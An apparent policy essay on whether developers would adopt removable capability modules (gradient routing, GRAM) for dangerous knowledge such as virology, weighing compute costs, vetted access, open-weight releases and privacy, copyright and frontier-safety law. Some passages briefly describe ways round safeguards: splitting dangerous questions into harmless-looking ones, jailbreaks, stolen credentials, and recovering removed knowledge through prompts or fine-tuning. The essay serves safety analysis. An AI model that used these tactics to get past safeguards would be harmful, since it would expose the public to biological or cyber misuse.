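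Anthropic's product work has concentrated on monitoring. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announces a system that looks for misuse while keeping the data in customer-controlled cloud storage. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers and three cloud providers, so the company will evidently take on complicated safety engineering when customers want the result.

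### Does joint training always win?

The people who developed gradient routing wanted a safety method that could compete economically with ordinary training. They thought that if it failed, the most likely reason would be an alignment tax too high for developers to accept.

In an online discussion of the early work, one reader argued that frontier developers would reject any safety method that interferes with training and lowers performance. Researchers had tried modular networks for years, the reader wrote, but these never caught on because a jointly trained model can share its parameters in the best way.

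However, developers will accept a modular structure when it benefits them. Many large models are now mixtures of experts, which developers adopted because they save computation, though the experts rarely divide by subject. GRAM also avoids the worst problem of older modular designs by keeping a large shared core that is trained on all the general text.

Still, separation seldom improves performance, as the argument claims, so a developer would need some other reason to choose it. In the fairest comparisons between separated and joint training, the separated model performed about as well as the jointly trained one or slightly worse, though BAR did much worse on code.

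### The doubt about a tenfold cost

Another reader of the 2024 work was unsure whether gradient routing could ever bring the alignment tax below tenfold, but thought its descendants might become essential to AI safety by 2030. If the tax is measured in training compute, a developer facing a tenfold tax would need ten times as much compute to match an ordinary model. The compute ratio is the inverse of this multiple, so it would be 0.1.

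The table converts the earlier results in this way. The first row compares the routed model with a weakly filtered one, and the other rows use an ordinary model as the baseline.

| Method and test text | Compute ratio | Compute needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Original gradient routing, Wikipedia, general knowledge | 0.20 | 5 times |
| SGTM, general knowledge | 0.95 | 1.05 times |
| SGTM, medicine, chemistry and environment | 0.62 | 1.6 times |
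| SGTM, biology, before deletion | 0.15 | 6.7 times |
| Looser SGTM, biology, before deletion | 0.70 | 1.4 times |
| GRAM, children's stories, core | 0.94 | 1.06 times |
| GRAM, 800 million parameters, core | about 1.0 | about the same |

The doubt was reasonable when only the original method existed, but newer methods have reduced the penalty on general performance to a few percent. The newer result closest to tenfold is 6.7 times, and it applies to the sensitive subject in the full version of the model, which a developer would want to sell to vetted biologists. GRAM seems to have solved that problem, since its virology ratio reached about 0.98 with the module fully on.

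These results come from small models, but they are still evidence against a tenfold tax at the frontier. Grok 4 used an estimated 170,000 times as much training compute as the largest GRAM model. For the core ratio to fall steadily from 1.0 to 0.1 between the two, it would have to drop by about 0.17 with every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, it would have dropped by nearly 0.7 over the range that Roland and colleagues tested, but it stayed close to 1 throughout.

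Isolating more text is also unlikely to produce a tenfold tax. By the earlier rough estimate, which counts only the updates that the shared weights miss, a developer would have to isolate 90% of the training text to lower the ratio to 0.1. The published tests still don't rule out a sudden change at large scale or damage during later training.

### Complexity and competition

GRAM's complexity may discourage frontier developers from adopting it. Roland and colleagues count complexity among eight things that a method for controlling capabilities has to balance, and they conclude that no method is best on all eight.

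In a race between developers, the time spent on implementation could matter more than the lost performance. Suppose a developer's training compute grows fourfold each year. If removable modules raise the compute needed for a given performance by a factor *m*, they set the developer back by

$$\Delta t = \frac{\ln m}{\ln 4}\ \text{years}$$

A factor of 1.05 amounts to a delay of about 13 days, and a factor of 10 to about 20 months. A factor of 10 would therefore rule the method out for anyone trying to stay at the frontier, while a factor of 1.05 would hardly matter. But if rewriting and debugging the training program delayed a release by three months, that delay alone would be about seven times as long as the 13 days. The developer could avoid some of the delay by testing the new code on smaller models while the current frontier model is still training.

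Customers switch quickly when a product disappears. Judd Rosenblatt, who runs AE Studio, described one case in the Hindustan Times' *How to Beat China and Make AI Safe*. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went offline in the summer of 2026, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 launched and overtook Anthropic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, at a sixth of the price. This is better evidence of what a developer loses when its model is unavailable than of what it would lose if the model were slightly less capable.

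Customers seem more patient with restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (July 2026) reported that businesses kept paying premium prices for Anthropic's models despite a backlash over cost and restrictions. That suggests a developer could survive a small loss in performance. But it weakens the commercial case for modules, because a company whose customers tolerate its present safeguards is under less pressure to replace them.

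Rosenblatt, who has a commercial interest in GRAM, wants the federal government to guarantee purchases of models whose dangerous capabilities stay absent under attack. He also argues that competition discards whatever makes the next model weaker. It is telling that one of the method's strongest supporters thinks it needs a guaranteed buyer. (His article also makes the results sound more advanced than they are. It mentions knowledge of bioweapons, for instance, while the published experiments used ordinary virology papers.)

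A more basic problem with relying on self-interest is that if someone used a model to start an epidemic, most of the harm would fall on people who had no dealings with the developer. The company would lose revenue and reputation, but these losses would be a small part of the total harm. It could therefore rationally reject a safeguard even if the benefit to society would easily justify the expense.

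### Selling restricted capabilities to vetted customers

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) made the business case for treating users differently. In its example, a vaccine researcher and a bioterrorist could both ask, in the same words, which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A developer that looks only at the text must either refuse the researcher or help the terrorist. An attacker can also split an obviously dangerous question into several that look harmless.

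Under Wybitul's proposal, the developer would sort sensitive knowledge into categories and decide what proof users must provide to access each one. An identity check, which costs under $2 per user, might be enough for moderately risky material, while the riskiest might require a biosafety certificate. If the developer asked for proof only where it would otherwise have refused, no legitimate user would be worse off, and some would gain access.

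Wybitul also estimated that a much cruder system, demanding proof for every question about pathogens, would affect about 0.85% of queries. He thinks most providers would accept that inconvenience. He expects the business case to get stronger as models become more capable, since deeper specialist knowledge is worth more to professionals and is also more dangerous.

This system could use removable modules as an alarm. The model would switch on its virology module whenever it needed that knowledge, and a separate program would detect this and check the user's authorisation. An attacker who kept the module from switching on would also lose access to the knowledge inside it. Wybitul describes the idea as entirely theoretical, and GRAM doesn't test it, because the developer turns each module on or off in advance.

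Wybitul's proposal also works with ordinary classifiers, which is roughly how Anthropic and OpenAI now control access. He seems to have been right about the demand for controlled access, but this demand alone won't lead a developer to change how it trains its models.

A removable module would make the public version harder to exploit, but someone who stole a vetted customer's password would still have access to the full version. Anthropic said when announcing its enterprise safeguards that some attempted misuse has involved stolen or misappropriated business credentials, which are hard to detect without monitoring for abnormal behaviour. The developer would therefore still have to monitor its vetted customers.

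### Fewer interruptions and a lower risk of suspension

Current safeguards inconvenience legitimate users. Toohey (2026), in *Anthropic's most powerful model comes with a kill switch aimed at you*, reports that when Fable 5 launched in June 2026, its classifiers sent any question they flagged as being about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (training another model on its answers) to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions and admitted that the filters sometimes caught harmless requests.

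If Fable had no virology module, Anthropic might be able to relax the biology filter and let Fable answer more harmless biology questions itself. Users would benefit if Fable answered these questions better without the module than a weaker model does with its virology knowledge intact. It probably would for questions that only touch on viruses. But the deletion would be less effective if Fable could still explain much virology.

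A developer might also want modules as insurance against losing a whole model. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, the US Department of Commerce barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within days of their release, after a report of a possible jailbreak. Anthropic responded by suspending both models, its best products, for everyone, though it said that the jailbreak was narrow and that other companies' models were vulnerable to the same method.

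Removing a virology module would probably not have prevented the order. The reported jailbreak seems to have concerned cybersecurity, since Anthropic said that security teams use the same capability every day. The order also covered Mythos, the version from which Anthropic would have had no reason to remove anything. Removable modules protect a developer most when the subject can be separated cleanly, which is difficult for cybersecurity.

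### Publishing weights more safely

Developers of open-weight models have fewer alternatives to removing capabilities, but they still have to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need it. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* described a test in which the company's researchers acted as attackers and fine-tuned its open model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, with a web browser for the biology tasks. Even then, the model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of biological risk.

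Thinking Machines Lab applied a similar standard to its open models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) reports tests by four outside organisations and a fine-tuning study of worst-case capabilities. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It is interested in reducing dangerous specialist knowledge by selecting training data or through later training, but calls this an active research question.

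Unlike developers behind the frontier, the developer of the most capable open model can't pass such comparisons without removing capabilities, because no equally dangerous model is already available. The incentive to remove capabilities is therefore strongest for the few companies leading in open weights, one of which has acted on it.

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model of roughly 3 trillion parameters. The Indian Express article *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training data and reinforcement-learning tasks but kept general coding skills. The company said it did not want its open weights to extend the frontier of cyber capability.

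On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Its failure rate doubled, but it could still do most of the tasks and outperformed the previous Kimi model. The scores, which nobody outside the company had verified, suggest that a developer will give up some performance on a dangerous skill even in a model it advertises as its most capable yet.

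It is less clear that Moonshot acted voluntarily, because China had proposed export controls on AI hacking tools the week before. Removing material from training takes longer than a week, so Moonshot must have started before the proposal, but it may have expected the rules. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent also reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model.

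With removable modules, these companies could also publish a version with the modules deleted and sell access to the full version on their own servers. Doing this with filtering would require a second model, although not always a second complete training run. Moonshot removed the material from mid-training (a stage between general pretraining and the final tuning) and from reinforcement learning, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. If both versions shared the earlier training, the company would have to repeat only those later stages, so modules would save much less than a full run.

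Filtering also does not fully address the risks of open release. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing weights. AISI tested filtering on protein models and found it effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. Deleting a module is meant to approximate filtering, so it could well have the same weakness.

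### Data that owners can withdraw

Modules could also give developers access to data they would otherwise never get. A hospital or publisher might contribute its text only if it could later withdraw both the text and whatever the model had learned from it. A developer could offer that option by using separate experts, as FlexOlmo does.

To make the same promise with GRAM, the developer would have to stop the text from updating any shared weights. Doing so lowered GRAM's scores on the children's stories, so the new data would have to be valuable enough to outweigh the loss. There seems to be little evidence on how many owners would insist on such terms. Publishers have licensed text to AI companies without removable modules, so payment may matter more to many of them.

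### Could a capable model recover what was removed?

All these benefits would shrink if a capable model could work out the missing knowledge or read it in a prompt. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues point out that the same doubt applies to data filtering. Their main reply is that the model would need extra computation to read the missing material and that a developer could watch for prompts containing it.

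The amount of text may not be much of an obstacle, because an attacker with one goal doesn't need the whole subject. The 800-million-parameter GRAM model trained on about 40 million tokens of virology, and Kimi K3.1 Pro can take in only 1 million tokens at once. That is still enough for a hundred papers of 10,000 tokens each, at a cost of perhaps a few dollars. Choosing the right papers would be harder, although a model with a web browser could help with that.

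Monitoring is the stronger part of the reply, at least for closed models. A prompt with a hundred virology papers is easy to notice, and the developer can ask who the user is. An attacker could spread shorter excerpts across several accounts, but each extra step takes time and creates another chance of detection. Nobody monitors the use of open-weight models, so the benefit of removing a capability from them depends on how hard the missing material is to find and use.

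A model can probably work out removed knowledge by reasoning more easily in some fields than in others. A model with strong programming skills can guess at a software flaw, run the program and try again. Consistent with this, Moonshot's model still scored 81.0% after the company removed the cyber material. But in virology, many important facts come from laboratory work, and a model can't check its guesses about a virus by running code.

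Practical laboratory skill may be especially hard for an attacker to replace. Wybitul cites a study in which frontier models had more tacit knowledge, the kind people usually gain through practice, than 94% of expert virologists. Some of this knowledge may be scattered across thousands of documents in small remarks about what goes wrong, which would be harder to paste into a prompt than a published procedure.

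Models that keep learning after release would need extra protection. If a deployed model updated its weights on text from its users, virology knowledge could build up in the shared weights. The developer would also have to send those updates to the right module, or prevent the model from learning from text about virology.

Since the developer would still need its classifiers, it would have to justify the cost of modules by the extra protection alone.

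### When a self-interested developer would say yes

The decision comes down to a comparison of private gains and costs. Let *V* be the extra profit from products that modules make possible, together with any training runs they save. Let *q* be the amount by which modules lower the probability of a costly safeguard failure, and *L* the developer's own loss from such a failure. Let *t* be the share of training compute lost to the method and *C* the cost of the training run. The developer also pays *E* for engineering and loses *D* through delay. It gains from adopting modules when

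$$V + qL > tC + E + D$$

Some invented figures show which terms matter. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion, the method wastes 2% of that ($20 million), engineering costs $30 million and a short delay costs $100 million, for a total of $150 million. If a safeguard failure would cost the company $1 billion, making it 5 percentage points less likely is worth $50 million. To break even, the developer would need the modules to bring in another $100 million, which it might never earn with a single public version. A developer that would otherwise train a second, filtered model from scratch would save up to $1 billion and should adopt modules at once.

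Adding adapters to a filtered base model could provide the same two versions with less engineering. A self-interested developer might therefore choose to build a model with removable capabilities but not need GRAM to do it.

The most likely early adopter is a company that leads in open-weight models, is worried mainly about biology, and wants to sell the complete version itself. A seller of closed models would have more reason to follow if jailbreaks in a subject that can be separated out kept forcing it to suspend products, or if strict filters began to drive away profitable customers. Either company would first want to see that a routed model can go through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning without scoring lower on the tests its customers care about. A developer that already sells smaller models could try the method on one of those, where a delay or slightly lower scores would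 do the least harm.

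## How law could change the decision

No law in the EU or the United States appears to require developers to build models with removable parts. Privacy and copyright law can make it expensive to keep certain data in a model, but adding an output filter, buying a licence or leaving the data out of the next model usually costs less than adopting a new training method. Developers would have more legal reason to choose removable designs if regulators tested what knowledge remains in a released model, and if courts and regulators accepted verified deletion in place of retraining.

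### Erasing personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, under certain conditions, to have a company erase their personal data. This right matters for a trained model only if the model still contains personal data. Regulators must decide whether it does case by case, according to *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates Europe's national privacy regulators. Under the opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant.

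If a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully, a regulator can fine the developer or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. Where partial erasure isn't possible, the regulator can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. The order has to be proportionate, and the regulator may consider whether erasure is technically and financially feasible and whether retraining would solve the problem. Deleting a model is therefore a last resort, but a company that ignores an order can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover.

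A developer has cheaper options to try first. The EDPB mentions output filters, later training meant to suppress personal data, and a channel for people to report that a model has repeated their data, so that the developer can consider unlearning. But it lists these as ways to limit harm when a company relies on its "legitimate interest" in using the data, not as proof that the company has erased anything. A developer can also make the model anonymous, in which case the GDPR no longer applies to running it, even if the original training was unlawful.

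Removable modules are poorly suited to most requests from individuals to remove their data. Each GRAM module covers a subject, whereas facts about one person may come from hundreds of unrelated pages. NULLs could remove a leaked customer list if the developer had treated the list as one source. The method would do less for someone whose details appear on many websites, because widely repeated facts are stored in the shared neurons.

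The feasibility test could even discourage developers from making capabilities removable. If a dense model makes partial erasure impractical, its developer can argue that an order to erase would be disproportionate, but a developer with a suitable module cannot make that argument. The incentive changes only if regulators are willing to order developers of dense models to retrain or withdraw them.

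### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to destroy models. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the FTC's 2019 settlement with Cambridge Analytica required the destruction of any algorithm derived even partly from data illegally collected from Facebook users. In 2021 the FTC gave the photo company Everalbum 90 days to delete models "developed in whole or in part using" unlawfully collected data. When the FTC proposed a similar order against Amazon's security camera company, Ring, CyberScoop counted five such cases since 2019.

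Read literally, the Everalbum wording would cover an entire GRAM model, not just one module. In GRAM's usual setup, specialist text sometimes updates the shared weights. Even if the developer turned that off, general text sometimes updates the shared weights while modules are on, so those weights adapt to what the modules have learned. FlexOlmo's developers have a better argument for deleting only the expert, because they finished and froze the public model before training any expert on the new data. A court might accept that deleting the expert removes everything built with that data.

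A developer could group text by legal risk as well as by subject, training the shared weights on text it clearly has the right to use and keeping text whose use might be disputed or revoked in separate experts. It would have to separate the text before any dispute began, and it should exclude text it already knows to be unlawful from the training data.

A frontier developer probably couldn't train a replacement in 90 days, so an order like Everalbum's could take its main product off the market. But the FTC now seems less inclined to issue one. Commissioner Mark Meador calls deleting data and algorithms one of "the more extreme measures", though he doesn't rule it out (Law360, *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*). *What Businesses Offering AI Should Expect From The FTC* (Ensor and Feldman, 2026) reports that the agency also set aside a 2024 order against the AI company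 Rytr because the case unduly burdened innovation.

### Copyright in the weights

A copyright holder has a stronger claim against a finished model if the model contains a copy of the work. European courts disagree about when a model contains a copy. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) describes a November 2025 case in which GEMA, the German music rights society, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. The Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics, regardless of how the parameters encoded them, because ChatGPT could reproduce them in response to simple requests.

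A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached the opposite result for the image generator Stable Diffusion. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) quotes the court's finding that the weights "do not store an infringing copy". Taylor Wessing think the results differed because the claimant in London, Getty Images, had not shown that the model memorised any of its works. Getty has permission to appeal, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*.

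Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment of 31 July 2026* (2026) contains the most detailed remedy so far. GEMA had sued the music generator Suno over five songs and the chorus of a sixth. The court ordered Suno to stop copying them for training in the United States, storing them in a model's parameters in Germany, and offering Germans a model that contains them. Each breach carries a fine of up to €250,000. The judgment is open to appeal, and OpenAI has appealed the earlier judgment.

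These orders apply to the model's weights, but they don't require Suno to delete or retrain anything. Moving the servers out of Germany would deal with storage there but not with offering the model to German users. An output filter would stop the songs from reaching listeners, but by the court's reasoning the copies would still be in the parameters. The filter would also make infringement harder to prove, because the court inferred memorisation from the outputs. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests responses to the OpenAI ruling, including filters, licences and retraining future versions.

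Of these options, a licence is the obvious choice for six songs. Munich Regional Court I noted that GEMA was willing to grant one and that Suno could avoid the injunction by taking it. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* puts the dispute's value for calculating fees at €600,000. That is far less than a frontier training run costs, although a licence for GEMA's whole catalogue would cost more than one for six songs.

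Removability could still help a developer negotiate licences. If its only alternative to a licence is to withdraw its model, a rights holder can demand almost as much as withdrawal would cost. If the developer could delete the work from the model instead, it could refuse an excessive price. But deletion would not cancel damages for past infringement. The works most likely to end up in court are also hard to isolate, because models tend to memorise text that appears many times in the training data, such as the lyrics of a famous song. A developer would have to find every copy and assign them all to the same source.

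American cases have put less pressure on developers to change their models' weights. In a case against Meta, the court ruled that the training was fair use after an expert could not get any of the models to reproduce more than about fifty words of the plaintiffs' books. Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion over pirated books, the largest sum in any of these disputes, but the settlement concerned how it had obtained the copies. It required the company to destroy the pirated files but did not require any changes to its models.

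### Frontier-safety rules

The laws written for the most capable models deal with dangerous knowledge, which is also GRAM's main focus. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 3,300 times as many as the largest GRAM model. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

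The Act leaves the choice of safeguards open. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives more detail, and following its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is one way for developers to show that they comply. The chapter's drafters assumed that it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists some of the chapter's examples of suitable safeguards, including filtering training data, changing the model's behaviour and giving users access in stages. A developer could offer removable modules as a safeguard, but could equally choose vetting and classifiers.

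Companies that release open-weight models have fewer options. Under the code, safeguards should be robust against jailbreaks and fine-tuning, given how the company releases the model. Classifiers can't meet that standard once the weights are public, so a company with a dangerous open model would have to rely on filtering, removal or something equally durable. EU law comes closest to requiring removal in this case, though filtering would probably be enough.

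California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 2027. Neither law prescribes a training method, so a company would have to build removable modules only if it had promised them in its framework.

Federal policy relies on developers' cooperation. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes a June 2026 order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. In September, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. A developer can satisfy both without changing how it trains its models.

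### A small chance of having to retrain

Modules might still be worth buying as insurance against a deletion order. Suppose that a training run costs $1 billion, that building for removal wastes 3% of it, and that the model stays in service for two years. (All the figures in this example are assumptions.) Let *r* be the chance each year of an order that forces the developer to retrain, *K* the cost of complying, and *m* the share of such orders that it could satisfy by deleting a module instead. The modules then save, on average,

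$$m\,\big[1-(1-r)^2\big]\,K$$

If *r* is 1%, *K* is $1 billion and deletion satisfies every order, the modules save about $20 million. They cost $30 million, so the developer is better off taking the risk. The table shows how high the yearly chance must be for the modules to pay for themselves. The last column adds $30 million for engineering.

| Cost of complying without modules | Orders that deletion satisfies | Break-even yearly chance | Break-even with engineering |
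|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (retraining) | All | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| $1 billion (retraining) | A quarter | 6.2% | 12.8% |
| $2 billion (retraining and lost sales) | All | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| $2 billion (retraining and lost sales) | A quarter | 3.0% | 6.2% |

The share of orders that deletion would satisfy matters as much as the chance of an order, and it is harder to guess. It depends on whether the developer happened to isolate the right data and whether the court accepts deletion as a remedy. A quarter may be too high for a mix of privacy and copyright claims, but the share could be much higher for a developer that keeps one disputed archive in its own expert.

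The table also assumes that the developer has no cheaper way to comply. If a $20 million licence would end the dispute, *K* is $20 million, and the modules would lose money even if the dispute were certain to happen. A developer that was about to replace its model anyway could also leave the disputed data out of the next training run at little extra cost, if the court gave it time. But the Munich court refused OpenAI a grace period, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI loses German copyright lawsuit over song lyrics reproduction*.

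A cautious company that could be ruined by losing its main model might pay more than it would save on average, as people do for house insurance. But there is currently little sign that forced retraining is likely enough to justify the expense on financial grounds alone.

### Rules that would shift the balance

The most direct legal tool is a design mandate, which would require developers to put specified knowledge in removable modules. A regulator could check fairly easily that the modules exist, but would find it much harder to check that they contain the right knowledge. A developer could comply with nearly empty modules while knowledge of virology ended up in the shared weights.

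A performance standard would test the finished model instead. For example, it could require an open-weight model to score below a set level on a virology exam even after an attacker has fine-tuned it on 300 million tokens of relevant papers, roughly the amount O'Brien and colleagues used against filtered models. The limit should be an absolute score, because a very capable model could have a low compute ratio and still have enough knowledge to be dangerous.

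Such a standard would let developers choose between modules, adapters and filtering, and it would reward whichever held up best for the least money. But its effect on adoption depends on what the regulator tests. Classifiers might be enough to pass a test that covers only the answers a company's service gives users, but they don't help if the test covers the weights. Testing the weights makes sense for open models, and for closed models if theft is a serious concern. The regulator would also need a secure laboratory and a private exam, because publishing realistic questions about weapons would itself be risky.

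Liability would change the developer's own calculation of costs and benefits. In the earlier hypothetical of a self-interested developer, modules cost $150 million in total and made a safeguard failure 5 percentage points less likely. If the developer had to pay for all the harm from such a failure, modules would be worth adopting once that harm reached $3 billion, even if they brought in no new revenue. A serious epidemic would cost far more. However, a victim would have to prove that the model made a difference, and no company can pay more than it has.

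Negligence law could also make modules a normal precaution over time. In a 1932 American case, a court held tugboat owners liable for a loss in a storm because their boats lacked working radios, which were cheap and reliable, even though most of the industry did not carry them. A court could hardly treat GRAM the same way before anyone has shown that it works in a finished frontier model, but the argument for liability would strengthen once one developer had used it successfully.

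Audits would help regulators and courts judge such claims, though an audit alone gives a developer no reason to adopt modules. An auditor with access to the weights could fine-tune the reduced model, compare it with a filtered one and inspect a sample of the labels. An auditor who sees only the company's written policies would learn very little about removal.

A safe harbour would give developers legal protection in exchange for removing disputed material from their models. The law could, for instance, exempt a developer from retraining if it deleted the material within 30 days and an auditor confirmed that the model behaved like one that had never trained on it. Deletion would then satisfy a larger share of orders, and that share makes a large difference to the calculation above. The safe harbour would also remove the disadvantage under the GDPR, where a developer that can delete data has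 fewer excuses for keeping it.

Existing law offers no such safe harbour. PPC Land reports that the Munich court refused to treat Suno as a mere host of other people's content, and Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* adds that complying with the AI Act was no defence. A new safe harbour would need a demanding test, or developers would use it to protect superficial unlearning. It should also preserve claims for past damages, so that nobody could train on unlawful data and then avoid paying by deleting it when caught.

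### Why a mandate would be premature

The history of gradient routing is a good argument against writing a specific technique into law. If lawmakers had required the original 2024 method, developers would have been stuck with a design that lost about 80% of the training compute in the Wikipedia test, even though better versions appeared within two years. A rule naming GRAM today could become outdated too, and it might exclude adapters on a filtered base, which did about as well in the main comparison and are easier to build.

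The evidence is also too limited to justify imposing the cost on every developer. GRAM's tests covered only models of up to 5 billion parameters and left out the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Developers might be unable to meet a mandate for cybersecurity without removing much of a model's programming ability. A mandate could also give the public false confidence, since a model can meet a rule about its structure and still relearn the deleted subject from papers that anyone can download.

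Supporters of a mandate can reply that developers won't pay for the missing tests themselves, because most of the benefit goes to other people. A government could address this problem by paying for a large trial or by buying models that pass a removal test. If a routed model then survived instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and a well-funded attack, a performance standard for biology in open-weight models would be a reasonable first requirement.
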